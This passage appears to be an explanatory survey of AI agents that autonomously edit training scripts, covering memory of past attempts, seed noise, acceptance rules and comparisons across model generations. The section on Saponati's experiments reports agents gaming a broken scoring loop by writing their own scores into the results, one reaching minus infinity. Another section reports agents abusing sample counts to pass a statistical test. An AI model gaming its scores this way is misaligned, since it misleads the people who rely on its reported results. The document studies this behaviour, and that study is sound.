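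- An agent that proposed one idea at a time improved the score by 7.1% on average.
- Proposing several ideas and running the first gave 6.9%.
- Letting a judge choose among the ideas gave 8.4%.
- Giving that judge a memory of similar attempts gave 10.7%, and this version beat the judge without memory in every session.

On two other tasks, Ji and Ding compared only the complete method with the one-idea loop. In image classification, accuracy improved by 2.85% with the complete method and 2.10% with the loop. In time-series forecasting, the error fell by 54.0% and 40.1%, respectively. These results cannot separate the effect of memory from the effect of choosing among several ideas. They also did not try summaries or full histories in live sessions, so the evidence that retrieving similar attempts works better than those simpler records comes only from the 366 pairs. Their budgets also leave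 out the model calls used for judging, which number 20 for a choice among five ideas.

The autoresearch sessions also show why a ban on failed ideas would be too crude. Lowering weight decay, a setting that keeps a network's weights small, from 0.2 to 0.15 made the score worse, but raising it in three steps to 0.35 improved the score each time. Of the edits the full method kept, 87% belonged to families in which another edit had failed.

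### Tracing a reported number to its run

An agent also needs its records when it writes up its results. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) checked 256 numbers in 18 papers that agents had written on open research problems. About four in five of the unsupported numbers were in the agent's files but came from the wrong experiment, metric or run. Some of the mismatches that Zhang and colleagues found may be of this kind.

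Alfaqeeh and colleagues found that a check that only searches the files for a reported number accepts 87% to 95% of misattributed numbers. Their own checker also tests whether the surrounding text matches the source. Of the 85 numbers it approved, 78 were traceable, but it approved only about a quarter of the numbers it examined.

A ledger that links each number to the file it came from avoids much of this detective work. The largest example is *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026), a November 2026 study led by Rehaan Ahmad and Samuel Schmidgall of alphaXiv, a platform for research preprints. In twelve weeks, 936 agents from 35 laboratories wrote 936 papers, mostly about small language models. Their ledger linked 1.92 million reported numbers to output files. When agents recomputed headline findings from those files, they reproduced every claim they tested.

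The agents were much worse at interpreting the numbers. Of 552 abstracts that reported no significant effect, 68% treated this as proof that there was no effect. In one case, agents plotted thousands of rate-limit errors, which a service returns when it receives too many requests, as a "collapse" of self-improvement. A ledger could trace every point on that plot to a real file. *From Trajectories to Evidence* (2026) argues more generally that knowing where a result came from does not establish what it supports.

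### Have longer contexts solved the problem?

A longer context lets an agent keep more of a session in view, but it is lost on a restart, and the agent may still overlook information in it. In *AstroMemBench*, external memory raised scores by 4 to 6 points even when the complete history fitted in a context of 262,000 tokens. Compacting the history at 128,000 tokens scored 3.5 points higher than keeping all of it. In *LabBook*, putting every earlier program and result in the context cost more than twice as much without improving the overall result. Neither study involved training scripts, but both fit Ji and Ding's finding that a judge does better with a few relevant attempts than with everything.

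An agent that remembers its past results may still use them badly. The Amazon agent retried 100 epochs despite the written ban. More information can even narrow the search. Maier reports that in controlled trials within the 936-agent study, agents that could see each other's scores clustered around an early leader instead of exploring.

The Amazon team had some success with a separate agent, the Criticizer, which reads the history only when progress stalls. In one session, the main agent had spent five runs combining compressed data about books, and the gains were shrinking. The Criticizer concluded that the problem was the input data, not the network, and told the main agent to use information about which books customers buy together. Over the next three runs, the share of cases in which the top six recommendations included the customer's next purchase rose from 5.48% to 5.98%. According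 to *AutoResearch at Production Scale*, the main agent also had summaries of past runs. However, the main agent ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the Criticizer on the stronger Claude Opus 4.6, so the stronger model may explain the insight as much as the separate role does.

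## How often does seed noise alone look like an improvement?

An agent that makes 100 useless edits in a keep-or-revert loop will keep about four of them on average, and its best score will look about 2.5 standard deviations (σ) better than the baseline, where σ measures how far scores typically fall from their average. How much this matters depends on how large σ is relative to real improvements. Measured values of σ for small language models range from about 0.0005 to 0.04 bits per byte, so a gain of 0.005 can be good evidence of improvement in one setup and indistinguishable from noise in another.

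### Why two runs of the same script differ

A network starts from random weights, and some starting points lead to better results than others. *Three-Phase Transformer* (2026) isolated this effect by training a 5.5-million-parameter network from five sets of initial weights while keeping the data seed fixed. The average perplexity was 13.85, with a standard deviation of 0.046. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so the standard deviation in loss was about 0.003 nats. The seed used in an earlier experiment gave the worst result of the five.

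The order of the training data also matters, because each adjustment to the weights depends on the ones before it. Dropout adds more randomness during training.

*Writing an LLM from scratch, part 32i* (2026) tried to separate the effect of the initial weights from that of later randomness. The author trained a model of 163 million parameters several times, at about three and a half hours per run on eight GPUs, and concluded that the initial weights cause most of the variation. But two of the three standard deviations in the post are too large, because the author did not divide by the number of runs. Recalculating from the listed losses with the usual formula for small samples gives standard deviations of 0.019 nats when everything varies, 0.009 when only the initial weights vary and 0.006 when only the later randomness varies. Each figure is based on three runs, which is too few to tell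 whether the initial weights matter more.

Rounding on the GPU is another source of variation. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 equals 0, but (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 equals 1. A GPU splits long sums among thousands of threads, and in some operations the order of the additions changes from run to run. The tiny initial differences can grow over thousands of training steps. PyTorch has a setting that forces a fixed order, but Hogan and colleagues' AlphaLab forbids its agents to use it, because many GPU operations have no fixed-order version and the script would crash. Some scripts don't have this problem. In *part 32i*, a run repeated with the same seed on a different machine more than a month later produced trained weights that were identical to the last bit.

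Machine speed also affects the score when a run has a time limit, because a slower GPU processes less text. In AlphaLab's 20-minute runs, Opus 4.6 noted in its playbook that throughput (text processed per second) was the best predictor of the score and explained about 85% of the variation.

### Why a fixed seed does not solve the problem

Many training scripts use the same seed for every run, but this doesn't guarantee a fair comparison. A seed only fixes the sequence of random numbers, and an edit can change how the script uses them. For example, if an agent adds a new set of weights to the first layer, the script draws extra random numbers to initialize them, so every later layer starts with different weights than before.

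An edit changes the course of training even if it leaves the random numbers the same. A different learning rate, for example, gives the network different weights after the first step, and the edited run then drifts further from the original. The change in score therefore combines the effect of the edit with chance variation between runs.

A fixed seed helps somewhat when both versions start from the same weights, because they then share some of the same random variation. But an agent that reruns its best script with the same seed may get exactly the same score and conclude that the result is reliable, even though the rerun only repeated the same random choices. Measuring σ requires runs with different seeds.

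The experiments in *part 32i* show that seed noise alone can easily look like an improvement. Gradient clipping, which limits the size of each adjustment to the weights, improved the loss by 0.014 nats. Changing only the seed improved it more, by 0.018 nats when going from 42 to 22 and by 0.038 when going from 42 to 67.

### How many useless edits does the loop keep?

Suppose that no edit has any effect, so every score, including the baseline's, is an independent draw from the same distribution.

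The first edit beats the baseline with probability 1/2, since either score is equally likely to be the better one. To be kept, the second edit must be the best of three scores, which has probability 1/3. In general, edit number k must be the best of k + 1 scores and has probability 1/(k + 1). The expected number of edits kept after N attempts is therefore

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{3} + \dots + \frac{1}{N+1}.$$

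For N = 100, a session would keep about 4.2 edits on average, and most sessions would keep between two and six. The chance of keeping at least one is 100/101, or about 99%, because a session keeps none only if the baseline is the best of all 101 scores.

This result holds for any shape of distribution, as long as ties are negligible. If the scores also follow a normal distribution, the expected gap between the baseline and the best score is as follows:

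| Useless edits | Expected number kept | Expected apparent improvement |
|---|---|---|
| 12 (one hour of autoresearch) | 2.2 | 1.7σ |
| 50 | 3.5 | 2.3σ |
| 100 | 4.2 | 2.5σ |
| 700 | 6.1 | 3.1σ |

The apparent improvement keeps growing slowly as more seeds are tried. In *torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need*, Picard tried up to 10,000 seeds on an image-classification task and found it surprisingly easy to get a result far above or below the average.

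The number of edits an agent keeps is therefore weak evidence of progress. The simple loop that Hogan and colleagues ran with GPT-5.2 kept 3 of 50 edits, slightly fewer than the 3.5 expected from luck alone. Some or all of the three may have been real improvements, but only the size of the gains could show that. In an autoresearch session described by The New Guard, Claude Opus kept 7 of 33 edits, compared with about 3 expected from luck.

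Comparing each edit with a new run of the baseline, instead of the stored best score, makes false improvements more common, because a useless edit then wins half the time. Zanolini and Le (2026), in *Who Moved the Frontier?*, tested this with an edit that only renamed a variable. It beat a new baseline run 8 times out of 20, for a total apparent gain of 0.085 bits per byte.

The stored score reduces false improvements because a lucky result is hard to beat, but it blocks real improvements for the same reason. Suppose the stored best is 2.5σ better than the current script's true average. An edit that improves the true average by 1σ must still score 1.5σ better than its own average to pass, which happens about 7% of the time. If the stored score had equaled the current script's true average, the edit would have passed about 84% of the time. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM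 Self-Improvement Loops*, call this possible effect "lock-in". Their experiments, in which language models rewrote their own instructions, were consistent with it but did not isolate it as the cause.

### How many runs does a fair comparison need?

If each score has standard deviation σ and the two runs are independent, the difference between the scores has variance σ² + σ² = 2σ² and standard deviation √2σ, or about 1.4σ. Even when an edit does nothing, the two scores will differ by more than 1.4σ about a third of the time.

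Averaging n runs of each version reduces the standard deviation of the difference to σ√(2/n). A common standard is to call a difference real only if a useless edit would produce one that large at most 5% of the time, which means a difference of at least 1.96 of these standard deviations. The agent also wants a good chance, say 80%, of detecting an edit that really works. For that, the true effect δ has to lie another 0.84 standard deviations beyond the threshold:

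$$\delta = (1.96 + 0.84)\,\sigma\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad n \approx \frac{15.7\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}.$$

To detect an effect as large as the noise (δ = σ), an agent needs about 16 runs of each version, or 32 runs in total. In autoresearch, that takes 2 hours and 40 minutes of training. Detecting an effect twice as large (δ = 2σ) takes only 4 runs of each version, or 40 minutes in total. Detecting an effect half as large as the noise takes 63 runs of each, or more than ten hours in total.

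The formula assumes that the agent already knows σ. If the agent has to estimate σ from the same runs, it needs 17 runs of each version where the formula gives 16, and 6 where the formula gives 4.

People who compete to train small networks quickly already have to repeat their runs. The *modded nanogpt* project, which runs the nanoGPT speedrun, accepts a new record only if the entrant submits enough runs to show, at the 1% significance level, that the average validation loss is at most 3.28 nats. An entry whose average is one standard deviation below the target would need nine runs.

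### How large is the noise compared with real gains?

The speedrun has very little noise. *modded nanoGPT WR* (2026), an account of attempts at the record, gives a standard deviation of 0.0014 nats. This rose to 0.0023 with an edit that changed the length of the training texts partway through the run, though the author suspects that too few runs may explain the increase.

*Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?* (2026) tested combinations of design changes in small language models. Repeated runs had a standard deviation of 0.0036 nats. Before repeating any runs, the study had estimated the noise indirectly by assuming that most of the changes had no effect. That method gave an uncertainty of 0.0102 nats for each measured effect, more than five times the uncertainty implied by the repeated runs.

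Autoresearch can be much noisier. Zanolini and Le made 26 five-minute runs on a port of it to other hardware and found a pooled standard deviation of 0.038 bits per byte. The standard deviation for individual versions of the script ranged from 0.011 to 0.112. Hogan and colleagues estimated about 0.05 for AlphaLab when the GPUs were busy.

The table converts these figures to bits per byte, assuming four bytes of text per token where the original is in nats. The last column applies the formula to a gain of 0.005 bits per byte.

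| Setup | Approximate noise in bits per byte | Runs of each version to detect a gain of 0.005 |
|---|---|---|
| nanoGPT speedrun (*modded nanoGPT WR*) | 0.0005 | 1 |
| Small models (*Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?*) | 0.0013 | 1 |
| 163-million-parameter model (*part 32i*) | 0.007 | 30 |
| Autoresearch port (Zanolini and Le) | 0.038 | 900 |
| AlphaLab with busy GPUs (Hogan and colleagues) | 0.05 | 1,570 |

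The last row treats AlphaLab's estimate as a standard deviation, though Hogan and colleagues do not say whether it is one. In the first two rows, one run of each version is enough only if the agent already knows σ.

A gain of 0.005 is typical of the edits that agents keep. In The New Guard, the session's seven edits improved the score by 3.5%, to 1.1001 bits per byte, an average of about 0.006 each. The gaps between the best networks in AlphaLab are smaller. Opus 4.6's top three scored 0.7578, 0.7587 and 0.7624, and noise of 0.05 could easily reverse their order.

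*Karpathy Autoresearch Explained* describes a session of 126 experiments on an H100 GPU that improved the score by 0.028, from 0.9979 to 0.9697. If all 126 edits were useless, luck alone would still produce an apparent improvement of about 2.6σ. If σ was 0.0013, that is 0.003, and most of the gain was probably real. If σ was 0.038, as in the port, luck could produce a gain of 0.099, more than three times what the agent achieved. The H100 runs were probably less noisy than the port's, because an H100 processes far more text in five minutes than a small machine does, but confirming this would have required a few runs with different seeds.

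Even the speedrun's low noise can be a problem when the remaining gains are tiny. Prime Intellect, which tested agents on the speedrun, reports that improvements were hard to distinguish from seed noise.

### When can a loop tolerate false improvements?

The main argument for tolerating false improvements is speed. Suppose an agent has time for 100 runs. If it tests the baseline and every edit 16 times, it can try only five edits. With one run each, it can try about 100 and is more likely to find a large improvement. In a loop that edited a prompt instead of training code, *TAME* (2026) found that keeping every edit that raised the score led to a larger gain than four stricter rules did.

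Many false improvements also do little harm, because an edit with no effect leaves the network as good as before and only adds some clutter to the script. Large improvements stand out despite the noise. On the autoresearch port, Zanolini and Le measured two real changes whose effects were about three and nine times the noise. A change with an effect of 3σ would usually beat the stored score even if luck had improved that score by 2.5σ.

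The agent can also check its kept edits later. If it has kept seven, it can make seven scripts that each leave out one edit, then run those and the full script four times each with different seeds. Those 32 runs take less than three hours in autoresearch and would reveal most edits worth 2σ or more. The agent can drop an edit whose removal makes no clear difference, although that edit may still have a small benefit.

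According to freeCodeCamp, about 20 of Autoresearch's roughly 700 experiments led to real improvements that worked together. The changes were found on 12-layer networks and later worked on 24-layer ones too, where they helped cut the time needed to match GPT-2, an older OpenAI model, from 2.02 hours to 1.80. A few useless edits could still be among them, because the changes were tested on the larger networks as a group.

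The case for tolerance is weakest late in a session, after the large gains have been made. In the logs that Ji and Ding studied, fewer than half of the late edits helped, and the average gain was tiny. If the stored score equals the script's true average, an edit that makes the script worse by half a standard deviation still has a 31% chance of being kept. The recorded best score keeps improving, while the script may be getting worse.

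It also fails when someone wants to know which edits worked, or by how much. Selecting lucky runs exaggerates their gains, an effect known as the winner's curse. In one of Zanolini and Le's simulations, the gains recorded for accepted edits added up to 2.2 times the true improvement. If an agent writes these gains into a playbook, later sessions will use the exaggerated figures.

The loop is also more likely to keep edits that make training less stable. Suppose the best stored result is 2σ better than average. A useless edit with ordinary noise has about a 2% chance of beating it, but one that doubles the noise has a 16% chance. The agent may then keep a script that is no better on average and much noisier, which makes every later comparison harder.

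## Do agents notice when a loss difference is only noise?

Agents sometimes notice that scores vary by chance, but don't reliably act on it. In a June 2026 experiment, three OpenAI models edited a training script whose reported score was a random number, and none realized that their edits didn't affect the score. Newer agents on another training task often measured the noise themselves, but they had been told in their instructions that it mattered. A harness that requires repeat runs before accepting an edit is more dependable, but those runs leave less time to test new ideas.

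### Agents whose score was a random number

Matteo Saponati, working alone, ran three related experiments in May and June 2026 and described them in *research loops and self-improvement* (2026). The experiments used a loop modeled on autoresearch, with five-minute runs and a locked scoring file. Each session lasted 4 hours and 15 minutes, enough for at most 51 runs. The agents were GPT-5.5, GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark. Spark spends less time reasoning, so it completes more runs per session.

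Saponati began with a working score and gave each model ten sessions. For comparison, ten more sessions used random search, which set a hyperparameter (a setting such as the learning rate) to a random value at each step. GPT-5.5 and Spark both beat random search and did about equally well, but GPT-5.3-Codex did worse. GPT-5.3-Codex mostly adjusted the learning rate, while the other two also changed the network's design.

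A week later, Saponati altered the scoring file so that it always returned the same number. GPT-5.5 noticed the fault most often and soonest, sometimes within five runs. GPT-5.3-Codex typically needed at least 20 runs. Spark never noticed, but it had only three sessions because of crashes.

The two models that noticed the fault tried to fix it, then began gaming the loop by writing their own numbers into the results, which it accepted as improvements. GPT-5.3-Codex lowered its number a little at a time. GPT-5.5 jumped to zero, tried negative numbers and settled on minus infinity. It then went back to ordinary experiments, noting that nothing could beat that score. Saponati thinks the loop may have constrained the agents too much.

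In the June experiment, the scoring file returned a fixed value plus random noise with a standard deviation of 0.02. Some agents remarked on possible noise in individual runs, but none worked out that the score was broken. GPT-5.5 came closest. When its other edits failed, it changed the random seed, far more often than it did with a working score. It could have used those runs to measure the noise, but it kept treating the score as a valid target. No agent wrote in its own number this time.

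A score that is only noise is harder to spot than one that never changes, because it can make a session look normal. If an agent makes 50 edits and the scores differ only by noise of this size, its best score will on average look about 0.045 better than the baseline. That is more than the 0.028 gained in the 126-experiment autoresearch session.

Two simple tests would have exposed the fault. The agent could have run the same script twice with the same seed. The two scores should have been nearly the same, but they would typically have differed by about 0.03. The agent could also have set the learning rate to zero so that the network learned nothing. This should have made the score far worse, but it would have stayed about the same.

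This was a small project with one harness and one company's models, so it can't show how common the problem is.

### Earlier gains that did not reproduce

Agents can retest old results. In March 2026, an autoresearch agent posted on Karpathy's behalf in the project's GitHub discussions, reporting on an overnight session. The agent had started the session by applying the best edits from an earlier one, such as halving the batch size. Its report listed its new findings separately from the earlier findings it had confirmed.

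Some earlier gains disappeared when retested. According to a note under Karpathy's name, a warmup over the first 5% of training "did NOT reproduce", and changing the random seed to 137 did not help either. That seed change was the last improvement on the project's published chart, and the retest suggests that the gain was luck.

The evidence against the warmup is weaker. Other parts of the script had changed since the earlier session, so the warmup may have helped the old script but not the new one. If the agent tried it only once, as it normally does in the loop, noise could also have hidden a small gain.

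### Requiring a fixed margin

A harness can replace "keep any edit that scores better" with a stricter rule. The simplest is a fixed margin, where the harness runs the unchanged script with several seeds, calculates the standard deviation σ of the scores, and keeps an edit only if it beats the best score by, say, 2σ. This needs no extra runs after the initial measurement.

A margin reduces false improvements but does not eliminate them. If an agent makes 100 useless edits per session and the noise follows a normal distribution, it will still keep at least one of them in about two-thirds of sessions, compared with 99% without a margin.

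The rule also rejects many real improvements. Even if the stored score contains no noise, a margin of 2σ cuts the chance of keeping an edit with a true gain of 1σ from 84% to 16%. A fixed margin therefore works best when the noise is small compared with the gains the agent is looking for.

### Repeating both scripts on fresh seeds

Repeat runs can detect smaller gains:

1. The agent runs the edited script once. If it does not beat the best score, the harness discards the edit.
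2. If it does, the harness trains the old and new scripts again, using the same new seeds for both.
3. The harness subtracts the scores seed by seed and averages the differences.
4. It divides the average by its standard error, which is the standard deviation of the differences divided by the square root of the number of seeds. It keeps the edit if the result is large enough.

Here is an invented example with four seeds, where lower scores are better:

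| Seed | Old script | New script | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9975 | 0.9966 | 0.0009 |
| 2 | 0.9991 | 0.9985 | 0.0006 |
| 3 | 0.9968 | 0.9970 | −0.0002 |
| 4 | 0.9982 | 0.9971 | 0.0011 |

The average improvement is 0.0006 and the standard error is about 0.0003, for a ratio of 2.1. With four pairs, the ratio must exceed 2.35 to keep the chance of accepting a useless edit below 5%. The evidence is therefore too weak to accept the edit, even though the new script did better on three of the four seeds.

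The seeds have to be new because the edit was chosen for scoring well in its first run, which may have been luck. Including that run in the average could make the edit look better than it is.

### Tests that allow a check after every run

An agent that misses the threshold may add a few more seeds and test again. Repeated testing raises the chance of a false alarm above 5%. It reaches about 14% if an ordinary 5% test is checked after each of five equal batches of data. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* reports that agents in earlier experiments abused the number of samples to pass the statistical test, so claims of a record now require eight runs on fixed seeds.

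A sequential test allows a check after every result. Shawn (2026), in *PACE*, bases one on a betting game for agents that revise their own prompts. The old and new prompts answer the same questions, and only questions that exactly one of them gets right count. The test starts with a wealth of 1 and bets half its current wealth on the new prompt each time. A win multiplies the wealth by 1.5 and a loss multiplies it by 0.5, so after *a* wins and *b* losses it is

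$$E = 1.5^{a} \times 0.5^{b}.$$

If the new prompt is no better than the old one, each is equally likely to win, and the average multiplier is (1.5 + 0.5)/2 = 1, so the wealth does not grow on average. Ville's inequality then caps the chance of the wealth ever reaching 20 at 1 in 20, however often anyone checks. The harness accepts the new prompt if the wealth reaches 20, which takes eight wins in a row, or ten wins and one loss. If the questions run out first, it rejects the prompt.

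The same test could compare training scripts, with each seed as one question, but it would take a lot of computing time. Eight wins in a row would take 16 training runs, or 80 minutes in autoresearch. The test also ignores the size of each difference in score, so it needs more runs than a test that uses it.

Shawn's 5% limit applies to each edit separately, so a session that tests 100 useless edits could still accept several. To keep the chance of any false acceptance in the session to 5%, the harness could limit each edit's chance to 0.05%. The wealth would then have to reach 2,000, which takes 19 wins in a row. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026) covers sessions of unlimited length by giving later edits smaller shares of the total allowed chance.

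### A final check on untouched data

Hundreds of comparisons on the same validation data can favor edits that happen to suit that data. One reader of the March session report asked whether so many experiments would eventually spoil the validation set. To guard against this, the harness can set some data aside before the session and score the starting and final versions on it at the end, when the agent can no longer use the scores to choose edits.

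Hu and Tang measured how much such a check helps when language models rewrite their own instructions. In sessions that used only 16 questions to select instructions, the reported gain was typically off by 15.5 percentage points. Scoring the first and last instructions on 64 unused questions reduced this error to 5.7 points and used about a tenth of the session's evaluation budget.

Training scripts seem less prone to this kind of overfitting. In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) had Claude agents edit training scripts for eight tasks, in sessions of up to several hundred iterations. Scores on untouched data stayed close to the validation scores throughout. Agents told only whether each network beat the previous best did at least as well as agents that saw the full score. The researchers suggest that the agents mostly choose between approaches that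 differ widely in performance.

Testing on untouched data does not reveal a lucky seed, though, because a network that started from unusually good weights may score well on any text. So the harness also has to retrain the script with new seeds. Bertran and colleagues did something similar when they had fresh agents rebuild the network from a description of at most 32 tokens. The rebuilt networks matched the originals at 38 of 41 checkpoints, but the researchers counted a shortfall of up to 5% as a match. For a score of about 1 bit per byte, 5% is 0.05, which is more than the March session's total gain of 0.028.

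### Do stricter rules produce better results?

The most detailed comparisons of acceptance rules concern agents that revise prompts, not training scripts. Most of the noise in those experiments comes from testing prompts on few questions or from randomness in the model's answers. Autoresearch has a large validation set, so chance differences between training runs matter more there.

Shawn tested small Qwen2.5 models on grade-school math. A separate model proposed changes to their instructions, and the loop scored each change on 40 questions. Shawn checked the accepted changes on 120 other questions and called a change false if it did not improve accuracy on those questions. When no large improvement was available, the ordinary keep-if-better rule accepted 13 to 21 changes per session, and 72% to 100% of them were false. The smallest model ended up 4.9 points less accurate. The betting test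 accepted fewer than one change per session.

These counts do not apply to autoresearch, where a loop that compares each edit with a stored best score keeps only about four of 100 useless edits.

Shawn also planted a harmful instruction, so that removing it would be a real improvement. The betting test accepted only that change and needed about 18% fewer evaluations than the ordinary rule. When Shawn made the planted instruction milder, the betting test gained 14 points and the ordinary rule gained 18, so the betting test prevented false changes but missed some of the available improvement.

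Hu and Tang's October 2026 study found less support for strict rules. They planned their main comparison in advance and ran eight sessions per rule in each of four settings. The final score overstated accuracy by 13 to 20 points with 16 selection questions and by 1 to 5 points with 256. Yet none of the stricter rules they tested gave reliably better final accuracy than keep-if-better. On a question-classification task, final accuracy under a standard paired test was 7.4 points lower than under keep-if-better with one model and 12.3 points lower with another.

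This may be because, with 16 questions, a new instruction can pass a 5% paired test only if it fixes at least five more answers than it breaks, a net gain of at least 31 percentage points. The first rewrite of a short starting instruction often helps, while most later rewrites make results worse. A rule that rejects the first rewrite because the test is too small can therefore lose most of the gain available in the session.

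Another study found the opposite. *SAGE* (2026) accepts a change to an agent's written skills only if the gain is statistically convincing and the change does not make too many tasks worse. According to *TAME*, this rule gave higher final scores than keep-if-better in all 20 settings. The studies used different tasks and methods, so it is unclear when a stricter rule will improve the final result. But they show that a session's own best score is a poor estimate of its progress when the test is small.

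### A spacecraft system that measures noise first

*Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy*, a June 2026 paper from MIT, applies several of these rules to training scripts. In its setup, Claude Sonnet 4.5 changes the settings of a script that trains a small network to steer a spacecraft. The agent can search freely, but the harness counts a result only after an audit.

In the first task, the network had to bring a spacecraft to a target, and the score was its average distance from the target at the end. The harness trained the baseline with ten seeds, which averaged 4.04 meters with a standard deviation of 0.26 meters. After the agent had run 57 experiments, the harness retrained the leading candidates on ten new seeds and required a candidate's average to beat the baseline by at least two standard deviations. The winning network averaged 0.101 meters, an improvement of 15 standard deviations.

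The repeat runs also changed which network came first, so a loop that selected networks by single runs would have kept the wrong one. In the second task, docking without entering a forbidden zone around the target, the network with the best single score got 0.33 (lower is better). Over ten new seeds it averaged 0.61, while a wider network averaged 0.38 and was more consistent.

Finally, the harness undid the agent's edits one at a time to see which ones mattered. In the first task, four of the nine edits seemed to have no effect when undone individually, but undoing all four together nearly doubled the error to 0.192 meters, so the harness kept them.

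The two-standard-deviation rule was easy to pass because the baseline was so poor. Random search's best run in the first task reached 0.635 meters, also about 13 standard deviations better than the baseline. Passing the rule shows that the final network beats the starting one, but not that each edit helped or that the agent searched well. A language-model session with gains close to the noise would be a harder test.

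### Are repeat runs worth the cost?

The spacecraft audit took at least 43 runs to verify a search of 57. Measuring the noise took ten runs, retesting the two leading candidates took 20, and checking the nine edits took about 13.

A harness can save time by retesting only the edits that look like improvements in a first run. Suppose a full test compares the old and new scripts on four fresh seeds, which takes eight runs. If the harness fully tests every edit, 100 runs cover only 12 edits. If it first tries each edit once and one in ten looks like an improvement, ten edits take 10 + 8 = 18 runs, and 100 runs cover about 55 edits. However, a good edit that is unlucky in its first run never gets a retest.

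False improvements do the most harm late in a session, so a sensible harness would search quickly at first, then repeat more runs as the gains shrink. Even if no runs are repeated during the search, the starting and final scripts should be rerun with fresh seeds before anyone quotes the improvement.

### Do agents test for noise without being told?

On the nanoGPT speedrun, Prime Intellect gave agents a slightly high estimate of the noise. In 62 of about 100 sessions, the agents measured the noise themselves instead of relying on the estimate, although their instructions didn't require this. In 42 sessions they also discovered that running the same script with the same seed gives slightly different losses, which the instructions had deliberately left out. This variation was much smaller than the variation between seeds, so several models began comparing scripts on a shared seed to detect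 smaller gains.

These agents' instructions gave a figure for the noise and required statistical evidence for a record, so the agents did not have to work out for themselves that a single good run was not enough. In an earlier speedrun experiment, described in Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), GPT-5.5 audited its own statistical claims, but that benchmark also required improvements to exceed the noise. The researchers thanked Keller Jordan, who created the speedrun, for an early reminder to measure the noise and remove unnecessary edits. Left to themselves, the agents tended to add components and rarely tried removing old ones.

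GPT-5.5 checked its statistics on the speedrun but chased lucky seeds in Saponati's experiment. The tasks differed in many ways, so the instructions may not fully explain the difference. A direct test would give the same model the same noisy script in two sets of sessions and mention seed noise in only one set.

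## What happens when newer models get the same training task?

Newer models make much more progress than older ones on the same training task. The best evidence comes from an August 2026 study by the AI company Prime Intellect, which gave 18 models the nanoGPT speedrun. In one day, Claude Opus 5 improved the training script more than twice as much as Opus 4.8 in the same harness. The stronger models mostly used the same ideas as the weaker ones but tested them more carefully. But this skill doesn't carry over to all research. Claude Fable 5, which won the speedrun, made no progress when the research group Epoch AI asked it to invent a training method.

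### What a fair comparison needs

A fair comparison between generations changes only the model and keeps the task, harness, software versions, time, compute and rules for labeling failures the same. The labeling rules can change the result a lot. In AlphaLab, GPT-5.2's failure rate was 1.4 or 14 times Opus 4.6's, depending on how one counts cancelled experiments. A fair comparison also requires several sessions per model, because results vary widely between attempts.

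Harnesses improve along with models. In Kampa and colleagues' benchmark, Qwen 3.6+ lost a session because its editing tool rejected a correct fix over a few spaces. If the next Qwen came with a tool that tolerated small spacing differences, it would get stuck less often even if the model were no better.

Changes in software libraries can also favor one generation of models. With a recent version of PyTorch, the older model is more likely to make outdated calls, even if the two are equally good at debugging. With an old version, the newer model may call functions that don't exist yet.

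Researchers also replace solved tasks with harder ones, which can hide progress. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) tested models on their organization's work in *We tried to automate Epoch*. They removed a chart-making task because Claude Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try. Suppose a model averages 65% on ten tasks and scores 100% on one of them. Removing that task lowers its average to about 61%, although the model hasn't changed.

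Pass-or-fail grading can hide progress too. In *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks*, Hu (2026) re-scored released runs from eight benchmarks. On one of them, ALE-Bench, the top ten agents had different contest scores but tied when graded on whether they beat the median human. The speedrun avoids this problem because its score is a number that can keep falling.

### Two early benchmarks

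In 2024, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, released RE-Bench, a set of seven machine-learning tasks that people and agents work on under the same conditions. Both get a starting solution, a machine with one to six H100 GPUs and a way to check their score. With two hours in total per task, the best agents scored four times as high as human experts. With eight hours, the experts scored slightly higher than the agents, and with 32 hours they scored twice as high. The 2024 agents quickly found early gains but made poor use of extra time.

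The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark followed in 2025. In each of its 19 tasks, the agent gets the script behind one nanoGPT speedrun record and tries to match the next record. It can also get hints, ranging from pseudocode to a description written like a research paper. Even with detailed hints, the models of the time struggled to reproduce the improvements, so a lack of ideas can't have been their only problem.

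### Eighteen models on one optimizer task

The August study used a version of the speedrun that counts how many training steps a network of 124 million parameters needs to reach a validation loss of 3.28 nats. The agent mainly works on the optimizer and its settings. The starting script needed 3,290 steps, and the best human script needed 2,600. Each of the 153 sessions ran on eight H200 GPUs without internet access, and the longest lasted more than eight days.

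A locked program accepted a record only if the average loss over the eight required runs was below 3.27859 instead of 3.28. According to Prime Intellect, luck alone would pass this test about once in a thousand tries. The margin is 0.00141 nats, and a one-in-a-thousand result lies 3.09 standard errors from the average, so the figure implies seed noise of

$$\sigma \approx \frac{0.00141 \times \sqrt{8}}{3.09} \approx 0.0013 \text{ nats.}$$

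This is close to the 0.0014 that *modded nanoGPT WR* gives for the speedrun. If an agent submitted 50 scripts, each with a true average of exactly 3.28, and their results were independent, the chance of at least one false record would be about 5%.

Claude Fable 5 got the best result, 2,726 steps, which closed 82% of the gap between the starting script and the human record. It had reached 3,010 steps after the first day, so about half of its improvement came later.

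Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* lists each model's best result. Four pairs of models from the same family used the same harness and the same reasoning setting:

| Older → newer model | Steps after 24 hours | Final steps (days of work) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 → Opus 5 | 3,180 → 3,045 | 3,018 (3.0) → 2,920 (2.9) |
| Kimi K2.7 → Kimi K3 | 3,240 → 3,135 | 3,240 (1.6) → 2,974 (5.1) |
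| GPT-5.5 → GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,234 → 3,160 | 3,234 (1.1) → 3,042 (6.1) |
| Grok 4.5 → Grok 4.6 | 3,160 → no result | 3,120 (2.7) → 3,220 (0.6) |

The two Opus models are the fairest to compare because they also worked for almost the same amount of time. Most of the other final results favor the model that ran longer. Grok 4.6 looks worse than its predecessor, but it worked for only a little more than half a day.

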